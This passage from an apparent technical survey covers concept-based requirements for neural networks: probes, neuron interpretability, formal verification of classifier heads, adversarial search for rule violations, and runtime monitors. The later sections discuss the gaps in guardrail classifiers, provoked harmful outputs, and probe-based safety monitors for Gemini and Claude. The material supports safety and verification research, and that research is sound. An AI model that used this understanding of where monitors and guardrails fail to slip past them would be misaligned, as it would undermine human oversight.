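Someone who is still designing the network can build the concepts into it. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, one layer has a neuron for each named concept, and each neuron is trained to match human labels. Later layers receive only those neurons' outputs, so a requirement can refer to them directly. This method needs a list of concepts fixed in advance and labels for those concepts on the training images. It also assumes that each neuron encodes only its own concept, but neurons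 often encode other information too, which researchers call leakage. For example, if the "red" neuron outputs 0.93 for stop signs and 0.97 for fire engines, both count as red, but later layers can use the difference to tell them apart.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels on the embeddings of a finished network. It learns to rebuild each embedding as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a long list. People then name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. The method assumes that embeddings are sums of a few directions. To be useful for writing a requirement, it must also produce the feature the engineer needs. If the list has features for "stop sign" and "umbrella seen from above" but none for "octagonal", the engineer still has to train a probe.

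Researchers can also read too much into what they find when they name it afterwards. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall that researchers once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. They point out that sparse autoencoders and probes can likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. One precaution is to repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the network and see how much of the result remains.

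### Can a single neuron serve as a concept?

The simplest concept map would use one neuron's activation as the concept's strength. For years most interpretability researchers ruled this out. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are the wrong unit because many respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network could store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. This could work because a space with n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones. On this view, a rule to brake whenever the "car" neuron fires would also trigger braking when the network sees a cat, and sparse autoencoders are needed to separate the concepts.

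In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped to find. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles, and estimates that about 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes much of what looks like mixing to neurons extending to related patterns. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% estimate depends on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job.

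Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, measured what a neuron adds to the model's computation when it fires. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, it added two unrelated concepts at once. This gives only limited support for using neurons as predicates, because a predicate depends on what makes the neuron fire rather than on what it adds. One of their neurons consistently adds the token "John", both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it concerns who wrote the Gospel of John. A security rule that used this neuron to detect password cracking would also flag text about the Gospel's authorship.

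In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to what a predicate needs. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is easy, because a passage about Colorado is much simpler to tell from a random passage than from one about Utah. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated uses, such as a Colorado neuron that occasionally responds to tornadoes.

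However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, the main directions of variation in the activations explain the network more completely and more clearly than neurons do. inneratom-ai (2026) replied to the Goodfire work in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counting how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, although the share of neurons needed falls. These counts show how little of the computation one neuron carries, but not whether that neuron is readable. The group plans to test the 90% figure directly.

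The disagreement may come partly from studying different parts of the network. A language model passes a list of numbers, the residual stream, from layer to layer, and each layer's neurons add to it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to be packed together in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Probes on language models usually read the residual stream, so they would still be needed there even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

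If he is right, someone choosing predicates could look through a catalogue of described neurons before collecting any labels. The predicate would then be a threshold on one neuron's activation, preferably a high threshold, since Tigges and colleagues find strong activations the easiest to describe. But the catalogue contains only what the network has learned. Cammarata found that small image networks have one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones have separate neurons for specific kinds, so there might be no neuron for a requirement about ambulances to refer to. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that chosen neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so for now a probe is usually the better choice for an engineer who has good labels.

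### Concepts that a linear probe can't find

If a linear probe does badly on new examples, the network may not have learned the concept, or it may encode the concept in a form that no weighted sum can pick out. For example, suppose z₁ is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and z₂ does the same for the verb. Subject and verb agree at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and disagree at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For any linear score v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + b, the scores of the two agreeing points add up to 2b, and so do the scores of the two disagreeing points. The probe needs both agreeing scores to be positive and both disagreeing scores to be negative, which is impossible because 2b would have to be both positive and negative. The product z₁z₂ does separate the two cases, since it is 1 when subject and verb agree and −1 when they disagree.

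Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, found that probes that multiply two linear scores beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points of AUC on a task about agreement between tokens, across several sizes of the Pythia language model. A failed linear probe is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks a concept.

Lee and Kondor also give a principle for choosing which type of probe to try next. Two networks with identical outputs can use different coordinates in their last hidden layer, related by an affine map, because the final weights can undo the difference. If a probe works in one network, the same family of probes should therefore contain a counterpart that works in the other. Lee and Kondor prove that, among families with a limited number of adjustable weights that combine linearly, only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet this condition. An engineer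 can therefore start with linear probes, which are degree 1, then add products of two activations, which are degree 2, and continue one degree at a time.

Another way to make a probe more flexible, used in one design in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), is to pass the activations through an extra ReLU layer, apply 16 probes, and flag a token if any of them fires.

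A probe that is too flexible doesn't show what the network has learned. At the first layer of an image classifier, the activations still contain nearly everything in the picture, so an engineer could attach a second image classifier there and call it an octagon probe. It would detect octagons very well, even if the original network had learned nothing about them. "If the network registers an octagon" would then mean "if the engineer's own detector finds an octagon", as in NeSAL, where the detector is explicitly a separate network.

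### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. Then they made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

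| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One inner layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One inner layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo because it can memorise almost any labelling. The linear probe also memorises a good deal. Control tasks can also change the choice of layer. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may give higher accuracy because it makes the word easier to identify.

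*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make the control task unnatural. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible solution is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. On this measure, a probe that has to memorise scores badly even if its accuracy is high.

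Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover a solution. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by learning only each state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

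A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the intended property. A probe meant to detect "octagonal" might instead respond to the word "stop" on stop signs. It could still pass a control task easily, because it has not memorised anything.

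## How is such a requirement proved, and what does the proof cover?

To prove "truck implies wheels more than ears", a verifier has to rule out every violation in the scope, including those in images that nobody has taken. Following every possible image through a classifier with millions of weights is usually impractical. With a concept-level requirement, the verifier can avoid most of that work if one embedding determines both the class and the strength of every concept, because it can start at the embedding and ignore the layers that produced it.

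### Splitting the network in two

Mangal and colleagues divide a classifier into an encoder, which turns an image into an embedding, and a head, which turns the embedding into class scores. In the ResNet18 classifier they tested, the encoder is nearly the whole network. The head is a single linear layer with 512 inputs and ten outputs, so it has only 5,120 weights and ten offsets.

Their Theorem 1 shows that checking the head is enough:

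(f, rep, B) ⊨ e if and only if (head, rep′, enc(B)) ⊨ e

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". On the left, e is the requirement, rep is the concept map and B is the scope, a set of images. On the right, enc(B) is the set of embeddings that the encoder produces from those images, and rep′ is the same concept map, but takes an embedding as input.

Let x be any image in B, with embedding w. The concept map gives each concept the same strength whether it starts from x or from w, because it uses x only to compute w. So "wheels > ears" is true of x exactly when it is true of w. The predicted class is also the same, because the head receives only w. All other requirements combine these two kinds of statement with "not", "and" and "or", whose results depend only on whether their parts are true, so every requirement is true of x exactly when it is true of w. Since every point in enc(B) is the embedding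 of some image in B, a requirement holds for all of B exactly when it holds for all of enc(B).

The theorem requires a concept map that reads the same embedding as the head. If the concept strengths came from CLIP's own image encoder, the verifier would have to analyse that encoder together with all of ResNet18. Mangal and colleagues therefore read ResNet18's embedding and convert it with their affine map. Probes on earlier layers, which Dankworth and Schwalbe prefer for simple concepts, would move the split back to the earliest of those layers and leave a larger head to verify.

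The difficulty is describing enc(B), the set of embeddings of the inputs in B. If B is all photographs of trucks, nobody knows how to do this exactly. Mangal and colleagues replace enc(B) with a box, which gives each of an embedding's 512 activations a lower and an upper limit. If the box contains every embedding in enc(B), a proof over the box covers all of B. But the box may also contain points that no photograph produces, so a counterexample in the box may not correspond to any image. And if a photograph's embedding falls outside the box, the proof doesn't apply to that photograph.

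### The requirement as a list of inequalities

The verifier looks for an embedding w that breaks the requirement. For "truck implies wheels more than ears", w has to meet four conditions:

1. Each activation lies within the box: lᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ uᵢ.
2. The head's score for truck is at least as high as its score for each of the other nine classes.
3. The affine map converts w into a CLIP embedding: z = Mw + d.
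4. Ears is stronger than wheels: cos(z, ears) > cos(z, wheels).

The first three conditions are linear. The fourth is not, because a cosine divides by the length of z. But both sides divide by the same length, so it cancels and leaves

z · ears > z · wheels

where "ears" and "wheels" are CLIP's directions for the two concepts, scaled to length 1. The whole search is now a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. Each one took at most a few seconds. A head with several nonlinear layers would need a more powerful solver.

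Mangal and colleagues have the solver find ε, the largest possible value of z · ears − z · wheels. If ε is negative, the requirement holds with some margin. If it is positive, the solver has found a counterexample, and ε measures how bad the violation is. Because the length of z has cancelled out of the comparison, ε grows with that length and is not a difference between two cosines. It can therefore reach 6, even though two cosines never differ by more than 2.

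They report results only for requirements on reasons, where the class comes first. They also tried requirements on behaviour, such as "ears implies not truck", but left out those results for lack of space.

### A worked example with two activations

Suppose an embedding has only two activations, w₁ and w₂, each between 0 and 1, so the scope is a square. The head outputs truck when w₁ − w₂ is at least 0.2. One probe measures wheels as w₁, and another measures ears as w₂.

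A point breaks the requirement "truck implies wheels more than ears" if the head outputs truck there and ears − wheels, which equals w₂ − w₁, is zero or more. The head outputs truck only where w₂ − w₁ is −0.2 or less, so no point meets both conditions, and the requirement holds across the whole square with a margin of 0.2.

Now suppose an engineer retrains the ears probe, and the new probe measures ears as w₂ + 0.5w₁. Then

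ears − wheels = w₂ + 0.5w₁ − w₁ = w₂ − 0.5w₁

The head still outputs truck only where w₂ is at most w₁ − 0.2, so the largest possible value is

(w₁ − 0.2) − 0.5w₁ = 0.5w₁ − 0.2

This reaches its maximum of 0.3 when w₁ is 1. The counterexample is the point (1, 0.8), which the head labels truck although wheels is 1 and ears is 1.3. Points like this fill 28% of the area that the head labels truck. Yet the network hasn't changed, and every image still gets the same class.

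Both results are mathematically correct. A verifier can't determine which ears probe is better, because it receives only formulas and no information about real ears. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their verification is sound only with respect to the concept map.

### Points that no photograph produces

The result can also depend on the choice of box. Suppose we keep the second ears probe, and the embeddings of all truck photographs lie on the line from (0.5, 0) to (1, 0.4). All of them meet the requirement, with ears − wheels between −0.25 and −0.1. The smallest box around them covers w₁ from 0.5 to 1 and w₂ from 0 to 0.4. That box includes the point (0.6, 0.4), which the head labels truck even though ears exceeds wheels by 0.1 there. The verifier would therefore report a counterexample, although no truck photograph has an embedding that violates the requirement.

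The problem gets worse with more activations. A box over 512 activations has 2⁵¹² corners, and the 21,000 photographs in the training set can lie near only a tiny fraction of them. In a linear program, the worst violation always occurs at a corner of the allowed region, so the verifier tends to return points unlike any training image.

### Which requirements held for trucks and cars

Mangal and colleagues drew boxes in three ways. The widest box for trucks covers the range from each activation's lowest value to its highest across all images that ResNet18 labels truck. A narrower box uses only the truck images that ResNet18 labels correctly. For the smallest boxes, they grouped the images that share a neuron pattern and drew a box around each group, which gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

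Every requirement had a smaller violation in the narrower box than in the widest one, and the group boxes had smaller violations overall. For trucks, "rectangular > patterned" came closest to holding. "Wheels > colored-eyes" was violated by a wide margin, because the box contains a point that ResNet18 labels as a truck but where coloured eyes register much more strongly than wheels. Different group boxes satisfied different requirements. Two truck boxes and one car box had no violations, but each contains only a single embedding, so a proof over it covers no more than a test on one photograph.

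Mangal and colleagues conclude that the requirements hold only in small regions, much as robustness proofs hold only around single images. They attribute many of the failures to noise, points in the box that no real image would produce. That is plausible, but a flaw in the classifier or an error in the affine map would produce the same failures. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to look for a real image whose embedding is close to the counterexample.

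They also tried to verify CLIP itself as a classifier, which needs no affine map. They checked 37 requirements for trucks and 32 for cars, each in boxes extending 0.25, 1 and 2 standard deviations either side of the average embedding. The verifier found a counterexample in every case. The worst violation was about 0.3 in the smallest boxes and about 6 in the largest.

These boxes may contain very few photographs. If the 512 activations varied independently along a bell curve, each would fall within two standard deviations of its average for about 95% of images, but all of them would do so for only about one image in 20 billion. Real activations are correlated, which raises that share. Even so, a box that excludes most real photographs can still contain a counterexample.

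*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that implements the approach used to find the neuron patterns behind the group boxes. The tool uses a decision tree to learn rules such as "if these neurons are above these values, the network outputs 5". A verifier then tries to prove each rule over a box around the training images that follow it. If that fails, the tool sets the activations to those of one image, and if that also fails, it sets the pixels to that image's as well. The last attempt always succeeds because it covers a single image whose class is already known. Anyone who sees "proved" in the output therefore has to check how large the final region was.

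In an example with handwritten digits, the tool proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, and 78% of test images of a 5 follow the rule. But the rule reads a layer of ten neurons in a network that chooses among ten digits, so it may do little more than restate the output scores. For a rule about the digit 2 that reads an earlier layer of 32 neurons, the tool ruled out six of the nine other digits and ran out of time on the other three.

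Gopinath and colleagues also describe a way to connect a rule about neurons to raw inputs. A verifier first proves that every input in some range produces the neuron pattern, then that the pattern leads to the required output. This would remove the guesswork about what lies in the box. But the first step requires analysing the encoder, which the split was meant to avoid, so the method suits small networks such as ACAS Xu.

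### A driving network from Audi

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) verified only the last layers of a driving network developed by Audi. The network is a standby for the main system. It takes camera images and outputs the next point and orientation for the car to follow. One requirement was that the network must never suggest steering to the far left when the road bends to the right.

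Since "bends to the right" has no definition in pixels, a small network learns to detect it from activations near the output. This network, called an input property characterizer, serves as a probe. The verifier searches for activations that the probe classifies as a right bend and that also make the remaining layers suggest steering to the far left. If none exist, the driving network meets the requirement for every image that the probe classifies correctly.

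The requirement is too hard to prove for every possible combination of activations, and limits calculated from the range of pixel values are too wide to help much. Cheng and colleagues instead recorded each neuron's lowest and highest values over the training images and searched only within those ranges. If a neuron's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6 in training, for example, the proof assumes that they will stay in that range on the road.

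This is an assume-guarantee argument. The proof guarantees the output only as long as the assumption holds, so the car has to check the assumption while driving. For each new image, a monitor compares the neurons' values with their recorded ranges and raises a warning if any value falls outside its range. The proof doesn't cover an image that triggers a warning, although the output may still be correct. If there is no warning, the proof applies, but the probe may still be wrong about the road.

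Cheng and colleagues found that a separate range for each neuron was often too loose, so in some cases they also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. The monitor then has to check these differences too. In the truck example, w₂ − w₁ lies between −0.6 and −0.5 for every truck photograph on the line. Adding those limits excludes the false counterexample at (0.6, 0.4), where the difference is −0.2, and the requirement then holds with a margin of 0.05.

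With these methods, they proved that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends right, as long as the activations stay within the recorded limits. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead, and they suspect the network itself is the reason. All the data came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, in different weather and lanes, so the monitor might raise many warnings on other roads.

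Some requirements never reached the verifier. For example, a probe for vehicles in neighbouring lanes did hardly better than chance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a network trained to output a path has discarded the information it doesn't need by its last layers. Splitting the network late leaves a small head that is easy to verify, but if they are right, the concept may be gone by then. An earlier split may preserve the concept but leaves more layers to analyse.

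They also consider how the probe's mistakes weaken the guarantee. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a right bend and the probe misses it. They argue that the proof then holds with probability 1 − γ, if the network behaves safely on the training images that the probe misses. This figure can look reassuring when the concept is rare. Suppose one frame in 1,000 shows a sharp bend and the probe misses half of these frames. Then γ is 0.05% and the guarantee is 99.95%, although the proof leaves out half of all sharp bends.

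### Activation patterns instead of boxes

Geng and colleagues define the scope with activation patterns instead of a box. Each pattern fixes some neurons as on and others as off. The verifier analyses the whole network, but the pattern makes this easier because the verifier has to consider only one case, on or off, for each ReLU neuron in the pattern, instead of both.

Geng and colleagues compared patterns with the usual neighbourhoods around training images. In one example, a test image of a 1 is 0.53 away from its nearest training image, measured by the largest difference in any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The network misclassifies an altered version of that training image, only 0.2 away from it, as an 8. A proof around the training image must therefore stop short of 0.2, too close to include the test image. They report that such neighbourhoods cover 0% of test images, while a pattern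 covers up to 84%.

They also checked which of the nine other digits the network could confuse with a 1, using four scopes. As before, δ is the share of training images on which a neuron must be in the same state before it becomes part of the pattern.

| Scope | Digits ruled out | Counterexamples | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.2 of one image of a 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| The same, and follows the pattern with δ = 1.00 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
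| The same, and follows the pattern with δ = 0.99 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Any image that follows the pattern with δ = 0.99 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The pattern with δ = 1.00 covers more test images but is too loose for most of the proofs. The stricter pattern's 84% coverage is the highest for any digit. At the same setting, patterns cover 71% of the 8s and 78% of the whole test set. The proof with no distance limit applies only to the digit 1.

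Such requirements are harder to prove for photographs. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, Geng and colleagues chose seven images that a known attack can alter so that the network misclassifies them. They lowered δ to 0.9, which makes the pattern stricter, and proved three of the seven safe at ten times the usual distance, though each proof rules out only one particular wrong class. Such a strict pattern may cover few images, as it did for handwritten 1s.

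### Requirements chosen because they already held

Before running the verifier, Mangal and colleagues kept only the comparisons that held on more than 95% of the relevant training images. For CLIP, this left 37 of the 72 truck comparisons. They reason that a comparison that often fails on ordinary photographs probably doesn't mean what its name suggests. This may well be true of the concept *text*, which did badly in their tests of the concept map.

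But a comparison can also fail often because the classifier is flawed. Suppose a classifier recognises trucks mainly by the road beneath them and hardly responds to wheels. "Wheels > ears" would then fail on many truck photographs, and the filter would remove it before the verifier could report the problem. The share of requirements proved after such a filter is therefore weak evidence of how many of the original requirements the network meets. If a requirement fails on 10% of training images, an engineer should keep it and investigate why it fails.

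A requirement can pass the filter while failing on up to 5% of the training images, so passing doesn't make it easy to prove. If ResNet18 labels any of those images as a truck, the widest box contains a real violation and no proof is possible. It would be useful to know how many of the reported failures have this cause.

A rule that is always right on its training images can still often be wrong on new ones, as Gopinath and colleagues found with CLIP. They looked for rules that predict when CLIP classifies an image correctly and when it makes a mistake, using 263,168 activations from each of 497 images. The best rule for predicting correct classifications made no false predictions on the training images, but only 67% of its predictions were right on new ones. For the rule that predicts mistakes, the figure fell from 100% to 36%. They tested these rules but did not try to prove them.

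### How far proof has got with language models

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied the same split to guardrail classifiers, which flag harmful prompts. They trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier's head has the same form as a linear probe, with weights v and an offset b. They collected the embeddings of 10,000 toxic prompts, drew a box around them and checked whether the head flags every point in the box.

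This check doesn't need a solver. For each activation, the worst value is the lower limit if its weight is positive and the upper limit if its weight is negative. The lowest score anywhere in the box is therefore

s_min = min(v₁l₁, v₁u₁) + min(v₂l₂, v₂u₂) + … + b

If the confidence at this score is above the threshold, the head flags the whole box.

None of the three classifiers passed, whether the researchers used one box or several smaller ones around clusters of prompts. Some of the 10,000 prompts themselves received confidences as low as 0.002, and a box around a prompt that the classifier misses cannot pass. The researchers describe the results as mathematical proof of safety holes, but running the classifiers on those prompts was enough to find these failures.

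The box is also a poor description of "toxic". For the Llama classifier, a box built from 9,900 toxic prompts contained only 23% of 100 other toxic prompts, although the classifier has an AUC of 0.99. Kezins and colleagues also can't turn a counterexample back into text, so nobody can read the prompt it might represent.

They also fitted a smooth probability distribution to the toxic embeddings and calculated how much of it the head flags. The result was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raises this to 100%, but the classifier then also flags 59 of 100 harmless test prompts. These percentages describe the fitted distribution, which may differ from the prompts people write.

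For models that generate text, the strongest guarantees so far are about outputs. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates limits on the probability that a model's reply to one prompt passes an automatic check, such as containing no leaked email address. The program runs the model to get the probability of every possible next token, extends the most likely unfinished reply and repeats. Whenever a reply is complete, it applies the check. Suppose the replies that pass have a total probability of 0.60 so far, and those that fail have 0.25. The remaining 0.15 belongs to unfinished replies, which could pass or fail, so the true probability of passing lies between 0.60 and 0.75. Because the program adds up the model's own probabilities instead of estimating from random samples, these limits can't be wrong by chance.

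Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on prompts that included instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour. They count a prompt as safe if the reply has at least a 90% probability of passing, and as risky otherwise. On 300 prompts in a test for toxic text, Qwen3-4B was safe on 142 and risky on 54, and the program couldn't classify the other 104. Llama-3.3-70B was safe on one and risky on 279.

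The replies in these tests were at most 32 tokens long, and each prompt in the toxicity test took about two minutes. The number of possible replies grows so quickly with length that the method can't yet handle answers of several paragraphs. Its guarantees also depend on the check, which for toxicity is itself a learned classifier.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use a concept direction, computed from class means, to steer a search towards harmful replies. They then add up the probabilities that the unmodified model gives to the harmful replies they find. The true probability of harm is at least this total. If the direction is poor, the search finds fewer harmful replies and the bound is weaker, but it is still correct. Because it is only a lower bound, it can show that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe.

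Neither method can prove that a model refuses whenever it registers a request as harmful. Splitting the network doesn't solve this, because a refusal is usually many tokens long. The model runs all its layers again for each token, with the earlier tokens added to its input, so no small head leads from the embedding of the request to the finished reply. A verifier that analysed only the final layer could at most prove a property of the next token, for example that a strong "harmful" reading rules out "Sure" as the first word, which would still allow the model to begin with "Certainly".

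## What can be tested or monitored when no proof is possible?

When a verifier can't prove or disprove a requirement, engineers can still test and monitor the network. Before release, they can search for inputs that violate the requirement, and after release, they can check each input as it arrives. One counterexample refutes the requirement, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it holds, because a better search might have succeeded. Checking inputs as they arrive gives no assurance about future inputs, but it works on networks of any size.

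### Searching for a violation

An ordinary adversarial attack starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and looks for a small change that makes the network misclassify it. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates how the correct class's score responds to each pixel and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score. It repeats this many times, keeping each pixel within ε of its original value.

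Dankworth and Schwalbe apply the same method to a whole requirement. They attach the probes to the network as extra outputs and use fuzzy logic to combine the probes' confidences with the class score into a single truth value. The fuzzy operations have a slope almost everywhere, so the attack can follow that slope to lower the truth value, as it does with a class score.

For "red and octagonal implies stop sign", with "and" as the smaller of two values, the truth value is

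max(1 − red, 1 − octagonal, stop sign)

Suppose a photograph scores 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.95 for stop sign. The truth value is the stop-sign score, 0.95, so the attack starts by lowering that score. If the same changes to the image also reduce the octagonal score to 0.3, the truth value can't fall below 0.7 until the attack raises the octagonal score again. The attack succeeds only if it produces an image in which the probes still detect red and octagonal but the network no longer outputs "stop sign".

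An attack on the requirement "not octagonal implies not stop sign" searches for an image that the network still classifies as a stop sign even though the probe no longer detects an octagon. An ordinary attack would discard that image because its class hasn't changed.

Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that the set of violations is never larger than the set of successes for an ordinary attack on the required class. An image violates the requirement "α implies l" only when the condition α is true and the required class l is false. An ordinary attack only needs l to be false, so every violation is also a success for that attack. Adding concepts to α can shrink the set of violations but never enlarge it.

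They call this a reduced search space, but the attack still searches the same pixels, and it is usually harder when fewer images count as success. The theorem is also of little use for "not octagonal implies not stop sign", because there it compares the violations with all images that the network classifies as a stop sign, which already include the photograph the attack starts from.

In their 2025 position paper, Dankworth and Schwalbe hypothesized practical benefits but left the experiments for later. They expected the violations to be especially informative examples for retraining.

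### Retraining on the violations

Dankworth and Schwalbe reported such experiments with two colleagues in October 2026. They used handwritten digits, German road signs, and a biased version of the road signs in which a small coloured rectangle in each image indicates the class. A network trained on the biased images can learn the rectangles and ignore the signs. The researchers retrained five types of network on a mixture of ordinary images and violations, and compared the results with those from retraining on PGD images. They measured performance by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier both finds most cases of a class and is usually right when it reports one.

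On the unbiased road signs, retraining on PGD images and retraining on violations gave F1 scores within 0.02 of each other. On the biased signs, the F1 score of one network, a vision transformer, rose from 0.132 to 0.926 with PGD images and to 0.939 with violations. It also rose to 0.925 with images altered to satisfy the rules *better*. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from retraining on altered images of any kind, and the search for violations added about 0.01.

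Retraining on violations usually gave less protection against ordinary attacks. On PGD versions of the unbiased signs, the vision transformer scored 0.689 after retraining on violations and 0.866 after retraining on PGD images. The higher score is unsurprising, since that network had trained against the same attack used in the test.

They also tested a language model that looks for memory-safety bugs in code. The rule required the model to report a bug whenever probes detected both a memory operation and a warning sign, such as a missing bounds check. Because code has no pixels to adjust, they rewrote programs without changing their behaviour and kept the rewrites that changed whether the rule held. Retraining on these raised F1 from 0.569 to 0.587, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. Ordinary adversarial retraining lowered F1 to 0.423.

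Dankworth and Schwalbe warn against judging a network by the share of rules it satisfies. A network that has learned only the coloured rectangles may register neither red nor octagonal. The "if" part of the requirement is then never true, so the requirement counts as satisfied for every image. A test report should therefore include how often the "if" part was true.

### Monitoring a pedestrian detector

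A monitor can raise an alarm when a requirement's truth value falls too low. It needs no labels during operation because it compares the network's output with concepts read from the same network.

Schwalbe and colleagues tried this with two object detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. To check their rule that heads and limbs belong to a person, they trained probes on each detector's activations to detect eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. They calibrated the probes with a Laplace approximation, which estimates the uncertainty in a probe's weights and averages the probe's confidence over plausible weights. The monitor scores how badly each pixel breaks the rule, averages the scores over windows of 33 by 33 pixels (about the height of a head), and raises an alarm if any window's average exceeds a threshold.

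An image counted as faulty if people the model missed filled at least half of some window. The monitor's AUC for picking out faulty images was about 0.63 for Mask R-CNN and 0.70 for EfficientDet. Calibration improved these figures by less than 0.01.

For EfficientDet, they report that the monitor can find at least 98% of faulty images while at least 60% of its alarms are correct. But their other scores suggest that nearly 60% of the images were faulty for this detector, so flagging every image would do about as well. A stricter threshold is more useful. With it, a single rule finds only about 10% of faulty images, but at least 95% of its alarms are correct.

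Engineers can also use the scores to choose images for inspection. Schwalbe and colleagues looked at the images that broke the rule most and found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box around a person when an obstacle visually split the person in two.

A second rule, that a person should have a body part, is meant to catch the opposite error, where the detector reports a person who isn't there. Its AUC was between 0.89 and 0.99, but its best F1 scores were only 0.08 to 0.25. The monitor ranked the errors well, but they made up only 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's detections and 0.03% of EfficientDet's.

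### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a language model breaks a requirement in 1 of every 1,000 outputs, and a monitor catches 90% of the violations but raises a false alarm on 1% of the other outputs. In 100,000 outputs, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 violations and also flags 999 of the 99,900 other outputs. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are real.

A second check that uses more resources can sort through those alarms. Suppose it also catches 90% of the violations it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless outputs.

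| Set-up | Outputs sent to second check | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | none | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Monitor, then second check | 1,089 | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| More sensitive monitor, then second check | 5,093 | 88 | 50 | 64% |

The second check removes most of the false alarms, but it also wrongly clears nine violations that the monitor flagged, and it can't catch the ten that the monitor missed. In the last row, a lower threshold lets the monitor catch 98% of violations, with a false alarm rate of 5%. This rate is acceptable because a false alarm from the monitor now leads to one extra check instead of a refused request.

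These figures depend on the two checks making independent mistakes. If both flag the same harmless outputs, the second check removes few false alarms, so it helps if the second check uses different evidence.

### Probes that guard Gemini and Claude

Google and Anthropic have built systems of this kind that use a probe as the first check. Each enforces a simple behaviour requirement that the system refuse if the probe detects a certain kind of harm.

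*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper compares several probe designs with a language model prompted to read each request and classify it.

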